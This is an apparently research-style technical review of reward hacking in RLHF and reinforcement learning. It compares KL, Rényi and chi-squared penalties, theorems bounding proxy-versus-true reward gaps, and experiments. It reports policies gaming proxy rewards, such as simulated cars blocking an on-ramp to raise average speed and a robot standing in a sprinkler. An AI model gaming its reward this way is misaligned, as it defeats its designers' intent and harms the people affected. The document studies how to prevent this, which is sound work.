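Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, to follow instructions. They then trained it with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps on prompts from hh-rlhf, a human preference dataset. For the proxy score, they used a smaller reward model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on the same data. They rescaled its scores using the mean and spread of scores on the starting model's answers, then applied the power. The penalty coefficient β was always 1, and α ranged from 1, where the penalty is KL, to 10.

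Every ten steps, they used a stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, to score the model's responses to 128 other prompts. They call this score the gold reward and use it in place of the true value.

With the KL penalty and κ above 1, the proxy score generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then leveled off. The proxy ranked any given set of answers the same way at every κ, so differences in ranking cannot explain why the raised powers did worse than the original reward under KL.

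The gold reward is itself a proxy. The Skywork model that produces it was trained on much more data than the small model and agrees better with human judgments, and the policy never trained on its scores. A collapse in the gold reward is therefore good evidence that something went wrong. A stable gold reward under Rényi penalties is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong, because the two reward models may share some mistakes.

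The Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty. Since Rényi divergence never decreases with α, a coefficient of 1 penalizes the same policy at least as much at order 10 as under KL. Some of the stability may come from policies that stayed closer to the reference policy.

Their numerical check of the tails is also less relevant than it looks. For κ = 8 under KL, the transformation raised the average of exp(−0.4r) over a sample of rewards from 1.80 to 5.77 million. A negative exponent gives the most weight to very negative rewards, so the increase demonstrates a heavy left tail, whereas catastrophic Goodhart comes from the right tail.

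Zhang and colleagues also tested adding heavy-tailed random noise to the reward instead of raising it to a power. Under Rényi penalties, the gold reward again rose and leveled off. They say the KL penalty was again unstable, but the settings and curves they report for this test cover only Rényi orders of 2 and above. In a separate study of attacks on a reward model, the gold reward eventually declined under KL but stabilized under Rényi penalties.

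### Does GRPO weaken the test?

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that the original GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, while a variant called Dr. GRPO does not. Zhang and colleagues used groups of four answers but don't state whether they divided by the standard deviation, so it is unclear what their experiment tests.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits the effect of one enormous reward. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit on an advantage in a group of G answers as √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four answers. As one of the four rewards grows, its advantage approaches this limit, the other three advantages approach −0.58, and the differences among those three vanish.

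Suppose four answers have rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The table gives their advantages before and after raising the rewards to the eighth power.

| Original reward | Advantage with κ = 1 | Advantage with κ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.34 | −0.66 |
| 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.42 |
| 0.4 | 1.34 | 1.72 |

If the original rewards were ten times as large, the largest transformed reward would rise from 0.0007 to 65,536, but the advantages would be the same. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying a group's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the normalized advantages. With only two answers in a group, every strictly increasing transformation gives the same advantages, because the better answer gets 1 and the worse one gets −1.

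So if Zhang and colleagues divided by the standard deviation, the power mainly changed how training compared the answers within each group. The best answer would have received most of the credit, or the worst most of the blame if its reward was the largest in absolute value. This would have happened even without extreme rewards, so the experiment is a weak test of a theory about rare, enormous ones. The division can also increase the effect of noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving it out improved results when rewards were noisy.

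Without the division, a reward of 65,536 would keep its full size, and the experiment would match the theory much more closely. But raising κ would then weaken the penalty relative to the largest rewards, since β stayed at 1. The collapse under KL might partly be due to β being far too small for rewards of that size.

### What the theorem bounds

Theorem 5.2 of Zhang and colleagues supports the use of Rényi divergence. It assumes that the score, measured from its average under the base policy, is sub-Weibull with parameter θ and scale C. Then for every policy,

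E[U under π] − E₀[U] ≤ C · (2^(1/θ) · (D_α + k)^(1/θ) + 2),

where k depends only on α and θ. A limit on the Rényi divergence therefore limits the rise in the average proxy score. No limit on KL divergence can do this for a heavy-tailed score without an upper bound.

The bound is very loose at small divergences. Suppose the original reward is standard normal and κ = 8, so that C is about 51. With the constants from the proof and α = 2, the right-hand side is about 600 million even when the divergence is zero and the policy hasn't changed. An answer would have to score about 12.5 standard deviations above average to earn a reward that large. In this case, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a much tighter bound, which is the standard deviation of the transformed reward times √(exp(D₂) − 1). With a divergence of 0.01 nats, the average transformed reward can rise by at most 143.

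The sub-Weibull assumption also excludes power laws, but a different argument covers many of them. If the tail index is a, then by Hölder's inequality, limiting the Rényi divergence of any order above a/(a − 1) keeps the average score bounded. For the power law with index 2 that starts at 1, the order has to be above 2. Limiting the order-3 divergence to 1 nat keeps the average score below 5, while a KL divergence of 0.0013 nats was enough to raise it to about 22.

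These results hold for a fixed limit on the divergence, but the experiment used a fixed penalty coefficient, which is a weaker safeguard. A policy that keeps only the base policy's outputs above a score s has a Rényi divergence of log(1/P(U > s)) at every order. If the tail is heavy, this divergence grows more slowly than s. For example, if P(U > s) = exp(−s^(1/4)), keeping only scores above 10,000 gives a divergence of 10 nats. With β = 1, the score minus the penalty is then at least 9,990, and a higher s raises it further. A Rényi penalty therefore has no optimum for an unbounded heavy-tailed score, like a KL penalty. It does prevent a policy from getting a huge average score while staying close to the base policy, but Theorem 5.2 alone can't explain why the gold reward leveled off.

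The theorem bounds only the proxy score, not the true value. In the illustration, the best possible limit on Rényi divergence gives an average true value of 3.3 with order 3 and 4.4 with order 10. With a looser limit of 5 nats, the threshold t rises above 5, only outputs with large errors remain, and the average true value falls back to 0.5. The rise in the proxy is bounded in every case. Bounding the gap between the proxy and the true value requires an assumption about how the two are related, as in guarantees based on chi-squared divergence.

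## Bounding the gap directly

Limiting a policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy also limits how far its average error can rise. This holds if the error has finite variance under the base policy, even if the error has heavy tails or depends on the true value.

### The bound on the average error

Let w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) be the factor by which a policy π changes the probability of output y. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared distance of this factor from 1:

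χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E₀[(w − 1)²].

The average error under the new policy, E_π[X], equals E₀[wX]. Since w averages 1 under the base policy,

E_π[X] − E₀[X] = E₀[(w − 1) · (X − E₀[X])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Therefore

E_π[X] − E₀[X] ≤ √(χ² · Var₀(X)).

The average score is the average true value plus the average error. If the average error rises by at most some bound, the average true value rises by at least the rise in the average score minus that bound.

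For example, suppose the error follows a power law with index 3 that starts at 1. It has a heavy tail, but its standard deviation is finite, at 0.87. If a policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy is 0.25, its average error is at most 0.43 (0.87 × √0.25) above the base policy's. If its average score has risen by 2, its average true value has risen by at least 1.57. No limit on KL divergence could guarantee this with the same error.

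The difference arises because chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when rare outputs become much more likely. Raising an output's probability from a tiny q to α adds about α · log(α/q) to the KL divergence but about α²/q to the chi-squared divergence. The construction behind Theorem 1 raised the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred, which added only 0.08 nats of KL divergence but gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

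As the threshold t rises, the KL divergence shrinks but the chi-squared divergence doesn't. It stays near 100 for a tail index of 2 and grows in proportion to t for an index of 3. The variance is infinite for an index of 2 or less, so the bound is infinite too. The bound is also infinite for a clipped score's error if the true value has such a tail.

### Correlation instead of error

The variance of the error depends on the units of the score and the true value, so a harmless difference in units, such as cents and dollars, can look dangerous under the bound. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) avoids this problem by using the correlation between the score and the true value, which doesn't depend on units.

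They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, for some r above zero, over the situations and actions the base policy produces. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a short talk on the paper, Laidlaw (2025) says the base policy represents the behavior the designers had in mind when they wrote the reward, or the behavior that supplied the data for learning it.

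By their definition, a policy that optimizes such a proxy is reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. In the traffic simulator, the optimized cars stop on the on-ramp and block everyone behind them. Highway traffic then moves faster, which raises the average speed, but the people on the ramp never get to work. Catastrophic Goodhart is a milder failure, and it wouldn't count as reward hacking if the true value stayed exactly at the base policy's level.

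This condition is much weaker than requiring |U − V| to stay below some constant everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues reject that requirement because real proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. A correlated proxy can still be very wrong about behavior that the base policy rarely or never produces.

### The theorem

Let σ_U and σ_V be the standard deviations of the proxy and true rewards under the base policy. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues holds for every policy π that never does anything the base policy never does:

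(E_π[V] − E₀[V])/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [(E_π[U] − E₀[U])/σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The proof resembles the derivation above. If we rescale U and V to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, the rescaled score minus r times the rescaled true value has variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Substituting this difference for the error X in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound and rearranging gives the theorem.

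The factor 1/r seems to make a poorly correlated proxy better than a good one. But the proxy can't rise by more than √χ² standard deviations, so the right-hand side is at most

√χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r,

which increases with r. With a chi-squared divergence of 1, the theorem can guarantee a gain of at most 0.27 standard deviations of true value at a correlation of 0.5, 0.63 at 0.9 and 0.87 at 0.99.

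A developer can't optimize the true reward directly but can optimize this lower bound, which amounts to maximizing

E_π[U] − λ · √χ², where λ = σ_U · √(1 − r²).

If the lower bound on the right-hand side of the theorem is above zero, the policy is better than the base policy. However, for every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but the lower bound stays at or below zero. There, a developer who insists on a guarantee has to keep the base policy.

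### Where a policy goes

The averages and the divergence in the theorem refer to a policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of time the policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. The average reward over this distribution equals the policy's return (its discounted total reward) up to a constant factor.

The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' choices of action in each state, so it can stay small even when small differences add up over many steps. Suppose a policy raises the chance of an irreversible mistake from one in 10,000 per step to one in 1,000. The KL divergence at each step is only 0.0014 nats, but over 1,000 steps the chance of making the mistake rises from 10% to 63%. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. One policy gave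 slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action choices alone can guarantee an improvement, whether it uses KL or chi-squared divergence. In RLHF with single answers, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, so the occupancy divergence equals the action divergence averaged over prompts. They expect the two divergences to differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

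In RLHF, the correlation is calculated across all prompts together. A reward model's zero point can vary from prompt to prompt, which lowers the overall correlation even if the model ranks the answers to every prompt perfectly. Subtracting a reference score for each prompt could therefore raise the correlation.

### The experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five environments. Besides the traffic and glucose simulators, they used a pandemic simulator in which the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out political costs. In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The last environment was RLHF, with Pythia 1.4B as the policy, a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy, and an 8-billion-parameter one standing in for the true reward.

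The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
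| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy became much worse than the base policy. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions made a large difference in the glucose and gridworld environments. Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence usually made a smaller difference. These comparisons use the joint distribution of states and actions. When the penalty covered only the distribution of states, KL did better than chi-squared divergence in the traffic and pandemic simulators.

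In RLHF, chi-squared divergence was more reliable than KL, though their median win rates were similar. In the median run, GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's answers to the base policy's 52.8% of the time with chi-squared divergence and 51.5% with KL. Across the five runs, the win rate ranged from 52.0% to 54.0% with chi-squared divergence and from 11.9% to 53.8% with KL, so one of the KL runs failed badly. Chi-squared divergence was also less sensitive to the coefficient. It improved on the base policy's median reward at five of the nine coefficients tested, while KL did at two.

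These results support the form of the penalty more than the guarantee. The researchers report the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, but a developer who can't observe the true reward couldn't choose a coefficient this way. For the chi-squared penalty on states and actions, the best coefficient was 0.2 · σ_U in three environments and 0.02 · σ_U in the pandemic simulator. The theorem prescribes these values when the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.98 and 0.9998, respectively. If a proxy's correlation was lower, the penalty was weaker than the guarantee requires.

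Outside RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues also had to clip the penalty itself. They trained a second network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits a state than the base policy does. The chi-squared penalty uses the exponential of this network's output, which can become enormous, and training crashed when this term wasn't clipped. The practical version of the method therefore limits the penalty, even though the theorem doesn't require a limit on the score.

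### Staying close to the base policy

Kwa considers the method restrictive. A policy that satisfies the bound can't be exponentially more likely than the base policy to reach any state, so he expects the method to be useful mainly when the base policy is already capable.

Suppose the base policy solves a hard problem once in a million attempts and the developer wants a new policy that solves it half the time. This change requires a KL divergence of only about 6 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000. If the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.99, the penalty in the theorem is about 70 standard deviations of the proxy. If a correct solution scores 10 standard deviations above average, the new policy's average score rises by only about 5. The theorem therefore guarantees no improvement, even though the new policy may be much better than the base policy.

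The pandemic results may illustrate this restriction. The best penalized policy scored −10.24, about a fifth of the way from the base policy's score to that of the policy trained on the true reward. For glucose, where the base policy was already a reasonable controller, the best penalized policy covered 86% of the corresponding distance.

Theorists have found similar advantages for chi-squared divergence when a model learns from a fixed set of human preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) proves that a KL penalty gives a strictly weaker worst-case guarantee than a chi-squared penalty, but notes that the two divergences differ little if the policy can't move far from the base policy. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) cites evidence that a mixed chi-squared penalty reduces over-optimization. All of these penalties limit how far a policy can move into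 regions where the score is unreliable, so they also limit how much it can gain when the score in those regions happens to be correct.

### The worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask which true reward would be worst for a given policy, among all those that have correlation r with the proxy. They then train the policy to do as well as possible against this worst case. If P is the proxy rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, their guarantee is

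(E_π[V] − E₀[V])/σ_V ≥ r · E_π[P] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_π[P]²).

The penalty now applies only to the part of the divergence that doesn't raise the proxy. A policy that raises the proxy as much as its chi-squared divergence allows has E_π[P] = √χ² and incurs no penalty, so its true value rises by at least r · √χ² standard deviations.

Like Theorem 5.1, this guarantee requires that the new policy never does anything the base policy never does. Otherwise, the worst case is arbitrarily bad, because the correlation doesn't limit the true reward in states the base policy never visits. Language models usually meet this condition because they give almost every text some positive probability, but the chi-squared divergence can still be extremely large.

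Liu and colleagues report that their method achieves better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all five environments they tested. They also develop a version for true rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. In this version, the worst-case weights show the developer which features the policy is most vulnerable to. In both versions, the developer must choose r, and a lower value makes the policy more cautious.

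### Error remains when both rewards are bounded

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, assume that both the proxy and the true reward lie between 0 and 1. They bound the difference between a policy's measured performance, which uses the proxy, and its true performance. The bound still has a separate term for the proxy's error:

√(1 + χ²) × root mean squared error of the proxy.

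They measure the error on the distribution that the reward model's training data came from, and the chi-squared divergence is from that distribution to the new policy's. Their bound has a 1 under the root because it covers the whole average error, whereas the earlier bound covers only the increase in average error from the base policy.

If the root mean squared error is 0.1 and the chi-squared divergence is 3, the average error is at most 0.2. If the divergence is 99, the bound is 1, which adds no information because both rewards already lie between 0 and 1. Bounding the rewards therefore limits the error but doesn't make it small.

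Using more evaluation prompts reduces the bound's sampling error term but not the proxy's error. To reduce that error, Tang and colleagues suggest fitting the reward model better or collecting preference data closer to the new policy's outputs. They also note that pairwise preferences don't usually reveal the proxy's mean squared error, because they don't give the true reward of any answer.

The clipping in the paper's title applies to the log-probability ratios used to estimate the KL penalty. Clipping makes the estimate less noisy but adds an error that more data can't remove.

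### What clipping does to the correlation

Clipping a score can raise or lower its correlation with the true value V, even when the distribution of scores is nearly the same. In one example, the score is V plus an independent error, where V is 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the error is 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. In a second example, the score equals V, which is 0, 5 or 100 with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. In both, about 90% of outputs score 0, most of the rest score 5, and 1% score 100 or more.

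With a ceiling of 5, the standard deviation of the error falls from 9.95 to 0.47 in the first situation but rises from 0 to 9.45 in the second. The correlation changes accordingly.

The correlation determines how much true value a developer gains by optimizing the score. Suppose the developer maximizes the average score subject to a limit on chi-squared divergence. If the limit is tight enough, the best policy multiplies each output's probability by 1 + √χ² · (U − E₀[U])/σ_U, and the average true value rises by exactly r · σ_V · √χ². The last column of the table uses a divergence of 1.

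| Situation | Score | Correlation with V | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores are errors | Original | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| High scores are errors | Clipped at 5 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| High scores are accurate | Original | 1 | 11.5 |
| High scores are accurate | Clipped at 5 | 0.43 | 5.8 |

In the first situation, the average true value starts at 0.5. With the original score, nearly all the divergence goes into making errors more common. With the clipped score, the average true value rises to 1.9. Theorem 5.1 guarantees at least 1.6 in that case, and the bound by Liu and colleagues gives the exact figure. In the second situation, clipping loses about half of the available value.

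The correlation is less informative once a policy moves far from the base policy. Suppose that a tenth of the outputs scoring 100 are worth 100, the other nine tenths are worthless, and all lower scores are accurate. Capping the score at 5 raises the correlation from 0.33 to 0.48, but under strong optimization it lowers the average true value from 10 to 5.5. A developer who plans to optimize hard should compare the average true values of the outputs that would remain after optimizing each score, as described earlier for choosing a ceiling.

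### Data that would separate the two situations

A developer can't tell from the scores alone which situation applies. A random sample of outputs with known true values may not help either. In a sample of 100, there is a 37% chance that no output scores 100 or more. In that case, every score in the sample is accurate in both situations, and the estimated correlation is 1.

Scoring takes little effort, so it is more efficient to score many outputs and have experts examine a few from each range of scores. Scoring about 300 outputs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that scores 100 or more. If an expert finds that this output is worth 0 or 5, the score isn't a perfect measure of true value. To estimate the correlation, the developer weights the experts' results by how often the base policy produces outputs in each range.

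In practice, some high scores may be accurate and others not. If each output scoring 100 is worth either 100 or nothing, and lower scores are accurate, a ceiling of 5 raises the correlation when fewer than about 17% of the outputs scoring 100 are worth that much. If experts examine 16 of these outputs and find them all worthless, the developer can be about 95% confident that the share worth 100 is below 17%.

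The experts also have to judge how much an output is worth, because preferences that record only a winner don't show this. A ceiling of 5 on the proxy lowers its correlation with true value from 1 to 0.43 if the outputs scoring 100 are worth 100, but raises it from 0.49 to 0.998 if they are worth 6. Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, study when plentiful proxy data can reduce the amount of expert data needed, but some expert data is still needed to establish how the two kinds of data are related.

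Very rare errors are harder to find. Suppose that one output in a billion has an error of one million. These outputs add 1,000 to the variance of the error, which makes its standard deviation about 32 if there are no other errors. Yet a sample of a million outputs has only a 0.1% chance of containing one. The chi-squared bound doesn't require the error to have a light tail, but if the tail is heavy, a developer who estimates the variance from a sample can badly underestimate it.

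Clipping helps with this problem. If the score has to lie between 0 and 5, an overestimate that occurs once in a billion outputs adds almost nothing to the variance, as long as the true value can't be hugely negative. But clipping also makes any very valuable outputs hard to tell apart from ordinary good ones, so the developer should use the unclipped scores to decide which outputs the experts examine.

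A correlation measured on the base policy's outputs may also not hold after training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how reducing a reward model's preference for one feature, such as length, can lead the policy to exploit a related feature instead. The paper attributes this to the trained policy producing different outputs from those used to check the reward model. A developer who clips a score because of its correlation under the base policy should therefore also have experts examine the trained policy's outputs.
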